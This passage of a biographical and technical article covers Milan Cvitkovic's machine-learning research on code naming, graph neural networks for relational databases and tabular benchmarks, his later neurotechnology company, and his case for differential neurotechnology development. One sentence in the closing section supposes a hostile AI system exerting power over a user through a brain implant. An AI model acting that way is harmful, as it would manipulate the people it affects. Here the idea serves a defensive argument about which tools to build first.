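# Milan Cvitkovic: from machine learning research to neurotechnology and AI safety

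## Education and career

Milan Cvitkovic is a machine learning researcher who became a neurotechnology executive. He completed a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 2020, worked in industrial research, and then joined a non-profit that sets up scientific projects. He is now chief executive of Integral Neurotechnologies, a company developing a deep-brain implant. In 2022 and 2023 he argued publicly that neurotechnology matters for AI safety, including in an essay titled "Neurotechnology is Critical for AI Alignment".

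Cvitkovic defines neurotechnology as any tool that directly observes or changes the state of a nervous system from outside, including drugs, brain scanners and implants. One kind is the brain-computer interface (BCI), which passes signals between a brain and a computer. In a 2022 talk in Lisbon for the internet-technology company Protocol Labs, transcribed as *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology*, he counted caffeine as a neurotechnology but not meditation, hypnosis or brain-training software. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

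### Doctorate at Caltech

Milan Cvitkovic, listed in Caltech's library catalogue as Michael William (Milan) Cvitkovic, earned a PhD in Computing and Mathematical Sciences at Caltech. He defended his 2020 thesis, *Deep Learning in Unconventional Domains*, on 10 March. His advisor, the theoretical computer scientist Thomas Vidick, sat on the committee with Yisong Yue, who chaired it, Adam Wierman and Anima Anandkumar. Caltech's announcement of the defence adds "Applications to Databases and Tabular Data" to the title. The library entry lists no earlier degrees.

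Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had by then made most of its progress on images, language, and game-like tasks in which a program acts on its input. Cvitkovic's stated aim was to extend it to areas where it had achieved little or where nobody had tried it. He chose the source code of computer programs, relational databases (data kept in several tables whose rows refer to one another), and single tables.

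Four chapters of the thesis adapt separate papers. Chapter 3 comes from *Open Vocabulary Learning on Source Code with a Graph-Structured Cache* (2018), which Cvitkovic wrote with Badal Singh and Anandkumar. Chapter 4 comes from *Supervised Learning on Relational Databases with Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which he wrote alone. Chapters 2 and 6 are less closely related to the thesis title. Chapter 2 surveys what engineers in East Africa wanted from machine learning, and Chapter 6 is theoretical work on what information a neural network should retain.

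### What East African engineers asked for

For *Some Requests for Machine Learning Research from the East African Tech Scene* (2018), the source of Chapter 2, Cvitkovic interviewed 46 people, mostly scientists, engineers and chief executives. He chose the region because he had work experience and connections there, though he does not describe the work. The paper lists research problems whose solutions would help local technology ventures. Cvitkovic notes that few of the problems are unique to East Africa, but practitioners there reported needing a solution to each one.

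Language came up often, because basic mobile phones are common and text and voice messages are among the few large sources of data. People switch between English and another language several times in a sentence. Every engineer in the sample who had worked with language models called this a significant problem, because most available training text does not mix languages. Software that identifies people's names has trouble with ones like Hope, Wednesday and Editor, and capitalization in text messages is too inconsistent to help. Many places also have no usable street address, so people describe where they live by landmarks, and software has to convert the description into a point on a map.

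Satellite pictures are the most plentiful open data about the region, but researchers had done little to design models for their distinctive features: exact locations, repeated views of the same place over time, and clouds. Many government offices and businesses kept all their records on paper, usually handwritten, and existing text-recognition software could not handle them.

Cvitkovic's interviewees most often asked for models that accept data in the form in which organisations already store it. Private businesses keep their data in relational databases, while most learning methods expect one flat list of numbers per example. Converting databases into such lists was one of the most time-consuming parts of a data scientist's work, and even skilled people made mistakes. Cvitkovic suggested a system that would build a model around a database's structure and train it without manual flattening.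 The method he published in February 2020, now Chapter 4, does much the same thing. The interviews plausibly prompted this work, although he justifies it in the 2020 paper with surveys of developers and data scientists in general.

The list has limits as evidence. Cvitkovic did not attribute problems to particular people or organisations, to protect privacy and intellectual property, so a reader usually cannot tell how many companies an item came from. Nine of the interviewees were students. A few findings are firmer because he gives them for the whole sample. For example, no interviewee reported using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), though some were curious about it.

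One item on the list was uncertainty. Cvitkovic reasoned that risk deters people from investing in poor regions, and that a predictive model reduces risk only if its users know how far to trust each prediction. The method in Chapter 6 also did best at estimating uncertainty.

### Minimal sufficient statistics

Chapter 6 adapts *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, a paper that Cvitkovic wrote with Günther Koliander of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, published in the proceedings of the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019). The paper builds on an old idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. A network that classifies pictures turns each picture X into an internal description Z = f(X), then predicts the label Y from Z. The description is *sufficient* if X holds no further information about Y once Z is known. A sufficient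 description is also *minimal* if any further irreversible processing of Z would lose some of the information about Y, which means that Z keeps only what is relevant to the label.

In the classical definition, "any further processing" includes every mathematical function, even though practical networks cannot compute most of them. Cvitkovic and Koliander require only that the description be minimal among those a given family of networks can reach, which is what "achievable" means in the title.

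To train a network towards such a description, one needs a number for how much of X survives in f(X). The usual choice is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. For a continuous input and a network without randomness it is infinite, whatever the network discards, so there is nothing to minimise. Earlier researchers had got round this by sorting values into bins or by adding noise to the network. Cvitkovic and Koliander define a new quantity instead, conserved differential information:

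C(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) − E[log J(X)]

Here H is differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. J is the Jacobian determinant, roughly the factor by which f stretches or squeezes the space around each input, and E is the average over inputs.

A small example shows why the subtraction helps. Let X be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A function that leaves X unchanged has output entropy 0 and no stretching, so C is 0. A second function doubles X and folds the upper half back down, so that 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. Its output is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, with entropy 0, so the two functions can't be told apart by their outputs alone. But the second function stretches everywhere by a factor of 2, so C is −log 2. The difference is exactly one bit, which is the information lost about which half X came from.

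Cvitkovic and Koliander prove that further processing of f(X) always lowers C unless the processing is reversible. The result they need follows quickly. Take all the functions in the family that preserve as much information about Y as possible, and pick the one with the smallest C. If its description still held something disposable, discarding it would make C smaller yet, which is a contradiction. For training they loosen this into a single quantity to minimise:

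H(Y | f(X)) + β H(f(X)) − β E[log J(X)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the description. The other two together equal β times C. When β is zero, the network is trained only to predict the label, and a larger β puts more pressure on it to discard information.

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network for every output dimension, so Cvitkovic and Koliander estimated it from a fraction of the examples. Training was still about eight times slower than normal, which they call by far the method's most significant drawback.

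They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared it with ordinary training and with the variational information bottleneck, a related method that relies on noise. On a 20-layer network trained on 40,000 pictures, the new method reached 81.6% accuracy at its best setting, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. On a small two-layer network, it reached 48.2%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary training, though the gap nearly closed when both used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

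The new method improved how well the network's confidence matched its results. A standard measure of this is negative log likelihood, where lower is better. The larger network scored 1.36 with the new method and 1.45 with ordinary training, at practically the same accuracy. With only 2,500 training pictures, ordinary training did better, scoring 2.98 against the new method's best of 3.24. This is a problem for using the method in the East African setting, where data are usually scarce.

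In another test, the networks had to detect photographs of house numbers, taken from a different dataset, mixed in with CIFAR-10 images. The new method matched or beat its rivals, but so did the version with β set to zero, which puts no pressure on the network to discard information. Cvitkovic and Koliander concluded that the result might be due to the way their network produces predictions rather than to the theory. They wrote that one possible explanation for the method's modest results is that looking for minimal sufficient statistics may be an unproductive way to think about machine learning. The paper's definition and proof have been more useful than its training method.

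### Amazon and PostEra

In an undated job advertisement, Integral describes its chief executive, Milan Cvitkovic, as a former AI researcher and software engineer, but names no employer for either role. The affiliations on Cvitkovic's papers provide some of the missing information.

Cvitkovic held some post at Amazon by February 2020, a month before his thesis defence. His database paper from that month lists his affiliation as Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing division, and gives an amazon.com email address for him. The byline doesn't show when the post began, or whether it was an internship or a permanent job. The 2018 source-code paper is not evidence that he worked at Amazon, because he gave his affiliation there as Caltech, while his co-author Singh worked at Amazon Web Services.

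Cvitkovic had probably left Amazon by December 2020. *TabTransformer* (Huang, Khetan et al., 2020), a paper on neural networks for tabular data, gives its four authors' affiliations as Amazon and PostEra, a company that applies machine learning to drug discovery. The other three have Amazon email addresses, but Cvitkovic used a personal one, so the PostEra affiliation is almost certainly his. It is unclear how long he stayed at PostEra or what his role was.

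### Convergent Research

According to Integral, Cvitkovic was also the first hire at Convergent Research, a non-profit that creates focused research organisations (FROs). An FRO is a time-limited non-profit team that builds one scientific tool or dataset. *Anastasia Gamick*, metascience.info's profile of Convergent's co-founder and president, describes the model as meant for scientific bottlenecks that neither universities nor companies are well structured to tackle. The job board Remote First Jobs explains that some projects are too big for an academic lab and not profitable enough for a start-up.

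According to the same listing, Convergent was founded in 2021. A job board is a weak source for a date, but 2021 fits the order of Cvitkovic's other posts, and a first hire would normally join soon after the founding. Integral doesn't give his dates or duties at Convergent.

Forest Neurotech is an example of an FRO in Cvitkovic's present field. According to *Sumner Norman*, Convergent Research's page on Forest's chief executive, the organisation dates from 2023 and grew out of Norman's research at Caltech on ultrasound brain-computer interfaces. Forest aims to monitor and stimulate activity across the whole brain with only minimally invasive surgery. In March 2024 Convergent Research announced $14 million for Forest from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Convergent already had ties to Schmidt. Wellfound's recruitment profile, *Convergent Research*, describes it as the first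 initiative of the Schmidt Futures Network, part of his philanthropy.

In more recent recruitment material, Convergent Research reports more than ten FROs and over $350 million raised. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that Cvitkovic joined the organization very early and that it grew quickly.

The FRO model is based on the belief that missing tools hold science back, and Cvitkovic has made the same argument about neuroscience. In the Lisbon talk, he said that the field is "bottlenecked mainly by tools" and that anyone who wants to understand the brain better should therefore build better instruments first.

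### Integral

Integral lists Cvitkovic as chief executive, Flip Sabes as chief scientific officer, and Stephen O'Driscoll as vice president of engineering. Sabes is a neuroscientist, a professor emeritus at the University of California, San Francisco, and a co-founder of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. O'Driscoll co-founded the health-technology company Verily and later directed device electronics at Science Corp, a neurotechnology company.

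It is less clear who founded Integral. Protocol Labs calls Cvitkovic its founder, while *Milan Cvitkovic*, a profile by Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, calls him a "cofounder". Neither Foresight nor Integral's advertisement names another founder. Sabes is an obvious candidate, but his title at Integral is chief scientific officer, and the advertisement credits him with founding only Neuralink.

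Integral existed by June 2024, but its founding date is uncertain. Protocol Labs calls Cvitkovic the company's founder and chief executive in its introduction to the 2022 talk, but the same page advertises an event in June 2024, so the introduction may date from long after the talk. The advertisement gives no founding date or funding figure.

Integral aims to treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. It first plans to make a miniature implant for severely affected patients that would sit deep in the brain, record and alter neural activity, and monitor symptoms. Surgeons already implant electrodes at such depths for deep-brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease that delivers electrical pulses, usually after drugs have failed or stopped working. Integral also wants to use its device for research. Recordings from the first patients would help explain what causes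 brain disorders, and the company would use that knowledge to develop better treatments for a much wider group.

In Lisbon, Cvitkovic argued that neurotechnology's therapeutic potential alone would justify making it a priority for civilisation, even for listeners who doubted the more futuristic uses he described later. He put neurological and psychiatric disorders at about 21% of the global burden of disease, and at nearly 40% when malnutrition, treatable infections and injuries were excluded. He also said that US funding for mental health research had been flat for twenty years.

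It is hard to judge from outside how far the implant has come. Integral promises "unprecedented capabilities" in its job advertisement, which doesn't give the number of electrodes, the first target disease or a date for a human trial.

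## Predicting names and variables in source code

Programmers invent names for the variables, functions and classes they write, often using abbreviations, brand names and technical terms. This causes trouble for language models with a fixed vocabulary, which learn a representation for each word on a list drawn up before training and label every other word "unknown". These models work fairly well on ordinary prose, where few words fall outside a long list. But in the Java code that Cvitkovic and colleagues used for testing, 28% of variable names contained words outside the vocabulary. They proposed a remedy, the graph-structured cache, in the paper that became Chapter 3 of his thesis.

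They treat a name as a sequence of words, so `addItemToList` consists of "add", "item", "to" and "list". This helps because many new names recombine old words, but it doesn't solve the problem. In *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020), Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues counted 11.6 million distinct words in a large collection of Java projects. Splitting at capitals and underscores reduced the total to 1.27 million. Even then, a vocabulary of the 75,000 most common words lacked 20% of the distinct words in their test code.

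Code also has a structure that prose lacks. A bracket may close dozens of lines after it opens, much of the text refers to distant lines or other files, and the computer often executes lines out of their written order. For this reason, many researchers had switched from treating programs as text to representing them as graphs. Cvitkovic, Singh and Anandkumar based their model heavily on a graph-based system that Miltiadis Allamanis, Marc Brockschmidt and Mahmoud Khademi published in 2018.

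### How a graph neural network works

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, joined by links. A graph neural network (GNN) makes a prediction from a graph in three steps.

In the first step, the network gives each node v a starting vector, which is a list of numbers computed from the node's contents x(v):

h₀(v) = S(x(v))

If the nodes are words, S can be a table that holds one learned vector per word.

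The second step is message passing, which the network repeats for a set number of rounds. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours w and adds the messages together:

mₜ₊₁(v) = Σ Mₜ(hₜ(v), hₜ(w), e(v, w))

The term e(v, w) describes the link, so different kinds of link can carry different messages. The network then updates the node's vector using the total:

hₜ₊₁(v) = Uₜ(hₜ(v), mₜ₊₁(v))

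After one round, a node's vector reflects its immediate neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. Cvitkovic and his co-authors ran eight rounds, so information could travel up to eight links.

The third step is the readout, which turns the final vectors into a prediction:

ŷ = R(final vectors of all nodes)

The prediction can be a number, a choice of one node, or a series of words. Training compares it with the correct answer and adjusts the functions S, M, U and R to reduce the error. The same functions apply to every node, so a trained network can process graphs of different sizes and shapes. This matters for the cache, which adds nodes for words that were absent from the training code.

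### The graph-structured cache

The method of Cvitkovic and colleagues has five steps:

1. A parser converts the Java code into an abstract syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are mostly the written symbols and names, and the nodes above them stand for constructions such as a function call or a class definition.
2. The program adds links for data flow and control flow, meaning how values move between variables and in what order the code runs. For `x = y + z`, it links `x` to `y` and `z`. It also links each use of a variable to the places where the running program could last have read or written its value. Every link has a reverse copy, so messages can travel both ways.
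3. The program adds the cache: one new node for each word found in the code's names, with a link to every variable whose name contains that word. "Variable" here includes functions, classes and parameters.
4. Each node gets its starting vector. A node for a language construction gets a learned vector for that construction. For a name or a cached word, the vector combines the item's Java type with the output of a small network that processes its spelling letter by letter. Cached words have a special type of their own.
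5. The GNN runs its rounds of message passing, and a readout suited to the task produces the answer.

Only the third step was new. The paper illustrates that step's purpose with a class named `getGuavaDictionary` and a variable named `guava_dict`, where "guava" never appeared in the training code. A model with a fixed vocabulary would label "guava" as unknown in both names, as it would any other new word, so it couldn't tell whether two unknown words were the same.

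With the cache, the graph contains a "guava" node linked to both names. In the first round, both names send messages to that node. In the second, the node passes on what it received, so each name's vector carries information about the other, however far apart they are in the file. The network can also use what it learned in training about "get", "dictionary" and "dict". It has no definition of "guava", but it can use the fact that the two names share the word.

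The cache doesn't record word order, so its links alone can't distinguish `itemToList` from `listToItem`. The paper suggests adding word order as a possible improvement.

### Experiments

The researchers randomly chose 18 repositories (collections of project code) from the 100 most popular Java ones on Maven, a public library of Java software. Together these held about 500,000 lines, not counting blank lines and comments. The researchers set aside all of Javassist, Joda-Time and Mockito as an "unseen" test set, and 15% of the files from the other 15 repositories as a "seen" test set. The model had not trained on the files in the "seen" set, but it had trained on other files from the same projects, and files in the same project tend to share vocabulary.

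In the fill-in-the-blank task, the researchers hid one use of a variable, and the model had to point to another place where the same variable appeared. A model that can do this could help find places where a programmer used the wrong variable. The task leaves out variables that occur only once. Random guessing among nearby variables scores 22%.

The variable-naming task is harder. The researchers replaced every occurrence of a name with a placeholder, and the model had to produce the full name, word by word. An answer counted as correct only if every word was right. For each word, the model with the cache combined two sources:

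P(word) = g × P_cache(word) + (1 − g) × P_vocab(word)

P_cache is a probability distribution over words in the cache, and P_vocab is one over a fixed vocabulary. The network computes the weight g, between 0 and 1, for each word. The model could therefore copy a word that was absent from training if another name in the same code contained it.

The table gives accuracy for four ways of handling words. All four models include the data-flow and control-flow links.

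| Handling of words | Blank, seen | Blank, unseen | Naming, seen | Naming, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | 80% | 59% | 19% | 4% |
| Spelling only | 90% | 84% | 20% | 6% |
| Word nodes without links | not tested | not tested | 26% | 8% |
| Full cache | 97% | 92% | 53% | 41% |

The paper reports relative improvements of at least 7% on the fill-in-the-blank task and 103% on naming. These figures match the gains over the best alternative on seen repositories, where the cache helped least. On unseen repositories, the full cache produced the correct name about five times as often as the best alternative.

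The cache helped much less with filling in blanks, where it raised the spelling-only model's score on unseen code from 84% to 92%. A model can often identify a missing variable from the way values flow through the code, without relying on the meaning of the variable's name.

In the naming task, the spelling-only model could process an unfamiliar word through its letters, but could only output words from its fixed vocabulary. The fairest comparison is therefore with the model that had word nodes but no links showing which names used each word. That model could copy new words into its answer, but scored only 8% on unseen repositories. Cvitkovic and colleagues concluded that the links are the key part of the cache, and the large gap between 8% without links and 41% with them supports this conclusion.

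They also removed the data-flow and control-flow links while keeping the cache. On unseen repositories, accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for filling in blanks, but only from 41% to 38% for naming. With a fixed vocabulary, naming accuracy on seen repositories was higher without the links (23%) than with them (19%), although the paper states that they improved performance in all its results.

The type of GNN also affected the results. The main experiments used a gated graph neural network, which updates each node with a unit taken from networks that process sequences. It reached 41% on naming in unseen repositories, while two other types reached 25% and 35%. Both of those also did far better with the cache than with a fixed vocabulary, so the cache's benefit didn't depend on one GNN design.

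Models with the cache took about 30% longer to train than those with a fixed vocabulary. The researchers attributed this to the large number of links to and from the word nodes. They had tuned the settings mainly on the fixed-vocabulary model, so the comparison probably didn't favour their method.

The evidence is narrow. All the code was Java from popular projects, and the researchers tested the model on wholly unfamiliar code from only three projects. They cut every graph to at most 500 nodes around the blank or the hidden name, and about 53% of the graphs had been larger. The results tables give a single figure for each model, with no range across repeated training runs. Small differences may therefore be due to chance, though the gains in naming are probably too large to be explained that way.

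### Later work

The cache soon appeared in another system, *Typilus* (Allamanis, Ducousso and colleagues, 2020), which used a GNN to predict the types of variables in Python, such as whether one holds a number or text. The researchers credited Cvitkovic's paper for the idea of adding a node for each word and linking it to the names that contain it, so `numNodes` and `getNodes` would both link to the node for "nodes". Typilus predicted the exact type 54.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a model trained with the same objective that processed code as a sequence. The researchers didn't test Typilus with only the word links removed, so it's unclear how much the cache contributed.

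A different solution to the vocabulary problem, byte-pair encoding, became standard. Karampatsis and colleagues applied this method, which builds a vocabulary out of pieces of words. It starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces into a new piece, and repeats. Common words end up as one piece and rare words as several, so no word is unknown. With 10,000 merges, the Java vocabulary shrank from 11.6 million entries to about 10,000. Wan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Code Intelligence*, list the graph-structured cache among the responses to the problem, but note that pre-trained models of code have commonly adopted byte-pair encoding.

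Variants of byte-pair encoding are still the most widely used way to split code into pieces, according to *From Where Words Come* (2026). Models therefore no longer treat an unfamiliar name as "unknown", but the pieces may not match the name's meaningful parts. In *TokDrift* (2025), Li, Deng and Nie give the example of `sortedLst`, which one model splits into "sorted", "L" and "st". They rewrote names in a different style, such as `sorted_lst`, without changing what the program does. Across nine language models, such changes switched an average of 9.26% of the affected answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

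Recovering names also remains difficult for some language models. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models on Java code after software had replaced the class, method and field names with meaningless ones. The best overall rate of exact recovery was 16.42%. This figure isn't comparable with the 41% from 2019, because Cvitkovic's task hid one name at a time and left the others as clues. The study didn't include the strongest current models. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, a survey with later updates, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) report that systems built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test based on real repositories.

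Researchers still use GNNs on code, usually alongside a language model. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) describes a GNN that helps a language model detect malicious Python programs. In *Modeling Code*, Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues (2025) fed a GNN's output into a language model as extra input, which improved its translation of code between parallel-programming systems. In *Deep Graph-Language Fusion for Structure-Aware Code Generation*, Tiftikci, Sharifloo and Mezini (2026) added GNN vectors inside the language model. Their graph supplies information about syntax and data flow, while the starting vectors for names come from the language model's own word pieces. Their method made generated Java code more similar to reference answers, but they tested it only on small models, with at most 285 million parameters, and didn't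 check whether the code worked.

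## Learning from relational databases and tables

Graph neural networks also suit relational databases because the references between rows can serve as links. In a shop's database, for example, each order refers to a customer and a product. Cvitkovic developed this idea in *Supervised Learning on Relational Databases with Graph Neural Networks* after presenting an early version at a 2019 workshop.

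### Flattening

The usual practice is to flatten the linked tables into one. As an illustration, take an invented shop that wants to predict in March which customers will return in April. Its customers table holds each customer's town and whether they returned, which is blank for a customer named Ana. Its products table gives a price of £30 for a kettle and £4 for a box of tea. Its orders table looks like this:

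| Order | Customer | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Kettle | 3 March |
| 2 | Ana | Tea | 20 March |
| 3 | Ben | Kettle | 22 March |

An analyst flattens these tables by giving each customer one row and creating columns that summarise the orders, such as their number and total value. Ana's row would show two orders and £34. A customer who ordered two £17 books would have the same figures, although Ana's tea will run out and the books won't. The analyst could add a column for products that run out, but would have to think of it first. Cvitkovic argued that flattening takes time and destroys potentially useful information about how rows relate.

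Deep Feature Synthesis, which James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni published in 2015, automates some of this work by repeatedly applying functions such as sum and maximum to linked rows to produce new columns. The columns are fairly easy to interpret, and any single-table method can use them. However, the number of possible columns grows very quickly, and training can't adjust the functions that produce them.

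### The graph method

Cvitkovic's method keeps the rows separate. For Ana, it would work as follows:

1. The program selects Ana's row in the customers table as the target. The value to predict is the blank one.
2. It gathers every row that refers to Ana, directly or through a chain of references, which gives orders 1 and 2. It then adds every row to which the gathered rows refer, which gives the kettle and the tea. Ben and order 3 stay out, although Ben also bought a kettle.
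3. It makes each row a node and each reference a link. Ana's graph has five nodes and four links.
4. It converts each row's columns into numbers. It rescales quantities such as prices, gives each category a learned vector, and splits dates into features such as the month and the day of the week. A small network, different for each table, turns the result into the node's starting vector.
5. The GNN passes messages along the links. After one round, Ana's vector reflects her orders. After a second, it also reflects the products in them.
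6. The readout combines the final vectors of all five nodes, giving some more weight than others, and produces a probability that Ana will return.

The program trains on customers whose answers are known. It minimises the average error

(1/N) Σ L(g(Gᵢ), yᵢ)

where Gᵢ is the graph for customer i, yᵢ is the correct answer, g is the network and L is a penalty for wrong predictions. Training adjusts the whole network together, including the category vectors, so nobody has to decide in advance how to summarise the orders.

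The rule for gathering rows can select too many when a table refers to itself. Cvitkovic's example is an employees table in which each row names a manager. He writes that the rule would select the entire database for a prediction about someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. His algorithm would actually do this for the person at the top, because everyone else's chain of references leads there. To avoid this, he suggests following each type of link only once.

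He also set aside target leakage, in which the input reveals the answer. For example, if the orders table already held Ana's April orders, the network could simply detect them.

### Results on three databases

Few relational databases were publicly available for research, so Cvitkovic converted data from three competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. The first task was to predict which shoppers would become repeat customers, using seven tables and about 160,000 training examples. The second was to predict loan defaults, using seven tables and about 308,000 examples. The third, from the KDD Cup 2014, was to predict which school projects on a donations website would count as "exciting", using four tables and about 619,000 examples.

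Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

| Method | Shoppers | Loans | School projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table only, logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| Main table only, boosted trees | 0.690 | 0.754 | 0.801 |
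| Deep Feature Synthesis, logistic regression | 0.696 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| Deep Feature Synthesis, boosted trees | 0.689 | 0.777 | 0.801 |
| Average of linked rows, no messages | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| Graph convolutional network, a simple GNN | 0.723 | 0.780 | 0.787 |
| Best of 12 graph models | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.789 |

The graph models performed clearly better only on the shoppers data. There the simple GNN also scored well above a model that averaged the same rows without passing messages, which suggests that the links between rows helped.

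On the loans data, the best graph model beat boosted trees with Deep Feature Synthesis by only 0.003, and the weakest of the 12 graph models scored below them, at 0.773. Deep Feature Synthesis also generated more possible columns from the loans database than Cvitkovic's hardware could handle, so he used a smaller set, which put the boosted trees at a disadvantage.

On the school projects, boosted trees that used only the main table beat every graph model. Deep Feature Synthesis didn't improve on them either, so the other tables apparently held little extra information. Cvitkovic's encoding may also have discarded useful information, because it reduced each text to its length and word count.

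These results were better than his earlier ones. In the 2019 workshop version, Cvitkovic compared an untuned GNN with teams that had entered two Kaggle competitions. It scored 0.577 on the shoppers task, against 0.583 for the median team and 0.627 for the best. It also did worse than the median team at forecasting demand for stock. The shoppers scores in the table are much higher, even for logistic regression, probably because Cvitkovic tested those models on held-out parts of the competition's training data. They therefore don't show that his later model would have beaten the teams.

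Chapter 4 of the thesis reports an intermediate version, which beat the other methods only on the shoppers data. Simple models that used just the main table did well on two of the three databases, so Cvitkovic suspected that his networks were processing the contents of individual rows poorly. This led him to study single tables.

### Deep learning on single tables

Neural networks for images exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels usually belong together, but the columns of a table have no such known structure. Boosted trees suit tables well because they use combinations of a few columns and tend to avoid overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training examples). Many papers had presented neural networks that supposedly beat boosted trees on tables, yet practitioners kept using the trees. Cvitkovic noted that the field had no standard benchmark that could explain the discrepancy.

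In Chapter 5 of the thesis, which includes work with Zohar Karnin of Amazon, Cvitkovic assembled a benchmark of 20 public datasets, ranging from about 1,000 to 425,000 rows and from 8 to 801 columns. He compared six types of neural network with boosted trees and logistic regression, using the same number of tuning attempts for each model.

The neural networks matched boosted trees on about half of the datasets and clearly beat them on only two. Plain networks did about as well as networks designed for tables. On four datasets, no model clearly beat logistic regression.

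In the chapter, Cvitkovic also proposed a task that favours neural networks, which he called subset-restricted finetuning. A model first trains on a large table without labels, then learns the actual task from a small labelled part of it, without further access to the rest. This could happen if a company trains a model centrally and then adapts it on a customer's device. He borrowed two training methods from language modelling. In one, the model fills in hidden entries, and in the other it detects randomly replaced entries. With 500 labelled rows from each of eight large datasets, networks trained in these ways generally beat boosted trees. First training on all 20 datasets gave no further advantage.

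In Chapter 7, Cvitkovic applied what he had learned to the database models. He changed how they encoded columns, added a small network for each table, and replaced the readout. The simple GNN's score rose from 0.684 to 0.723 on the shoppers data and from 0.745 to 0.787 on the school projects. These are the scores in the 2020 paper. He made the changes together, so it is unclear which helped most.

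### TabTransformer

Cvitkovic was also the third of four authors of *TabTransformer* (2020), which develops the same ideas. A short version, *Tabular Data Modeling via Contextual Embeddings* (Huang, Khetan and colleagues, 2021), lists PostEra directly under his name, which confirms the affiliation.

The model gives each entry in a category column, such as "teacher" in a job column, a vector that identifies both the column and the value. Six Transformer layers, the type used in language models, then update each vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The vector for a job can therefore depend on the person's education. A final network combines the results with the numerical columns, which skip the Transformer layers.

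Huang and colleagues reported that TabTransformer averaged 82.8 out of 100 across 15 datasets, on the same measure as above, compared with 81.8 for a plain network and 82.9 for boosted trees. It outperformed its rivals on the larger datasets when 500 rows were labelled and the rest were not, scoring 73.1, compared with 71.0 for the best rival and 66.5 for boosted trees. On smaller datasets with 50 labels, simpler networks scored higher. Amazon Web Services includes TabTransformer in its customer documentation as a method for tasks such as classification and ranking.

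### Later work

Treating databases as graphs has since become an active research area. *Relational Deep Learning* (2023) uses the same basic design as Cvitkovic's paper, with a node for each row and a link for each reference, but adds time to the graph. This helps with the leakage problem because a model can exclude rows dated after the prediction.

*RelBench* (2024) supplied the public databases and standard tasks that Cvitkovic had found lacking. It describes relational deep learning as the first approach to train a neural network end to end with access to all the predictive information in a database. That claim is questionable, because Cvitkovic had trained networks end to end on linked rows almost four years earlier. *Transformers Meet Relational Databases* (2024) cites his paper, but it is unclear whether the main papers of 2025 and 2026 do.

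Researchers have also questioned whether every row should become a node. Cvitkovic noticed that each school project in his data had exactly one essay, so merging the project and essay tables would have made the graphs smaller. *RDB2G-Bench* (2025) provides recorded results for about 50,000 ways of turning databases into graphs, so researchers can compare these choices without retraining each model.

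By 2026, many researchers were trying to build a single model for any database. Cvitkovic had suspected in 2020 that the greatest advantage of GNNs would be transfer learning, which means reusing what a model has learned from other data. The new models train on many databases or tasks, then adapt to a new one from a few labelled examples, without retraining. In experiments covering 41 tasks on real databases, *KumoRFM-2* (2026) outperformed task-specific models. Because real databases are often private, Wang, You and colleagues trained a model entirely on more than two million artificial tasks (*Relational In-Context Learning via Synthetic Pre-training with Structural Prior*, 2026). It performed strongly on 19 real tasks.

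Making predictions without labelled examples is harder. According to *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* (2026), a model called Griffin can do this but averages only 64 out of 100 on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 50.

Researchers have also returned to flattening. *RDBLearn* (2026) describes a system that automatically summarises linked rows in a single table and passes it to a general model pretrained on tabular data. The system performed well on several benchmarks without a specialised network for databases. This weakens Cvitkovic's case against flattening, since a strong single-table model may make up for much of the lost information. But *KumoRFM-2*, which works on the linked tables directly, beat general single-table models, so keeping the links may still help.

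## The case for neurotechnology in AI safety

Cvitkovic made his first long argument about neurotechnology and AI in *Cause Area* (2022), a report on what he calls differential neurotechnology development. He wrote it with help from three research assistants and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible. He also entered a shorter version for a prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He returned to the subject in his Lisbon talk the same year and in his 2023 essay.

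### Building the safer tools first

Differential neurotechnology development means building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies first. It applies a broader idea called differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces that idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The order matters because some tools are safer than others. For example, a scanner that only reads brain activity gives a hostile AI system less power over the user than an implant that can also change brain activity, which is a reason to develop the scanner first.

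Cvitkovic found only one organisation with this stated goal, Neuralink, which had raised $363 million in six years. Neuralink hopes to "merge" humans with AI, but he noted that people disagreed about what this meant and whether it would help.

Cvitkovic estimated the dollar value of the medical benefits but not of the benefits for AI safety. Neurological and psychiatric disorders caused the loss of about 530 million years of healthy life in 2019. At Open Philanthropy's value of $100,000 per healthy year, curing them all would have been worth $53 trillion. He argued more modestly that neurotechnology deserved a place in a portfolio of AI safety efforts. One reason was that the field mostly employs neurobiologists and biomedical engineers, so it would take few people away from other safety research.

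### How neurotechnology might help

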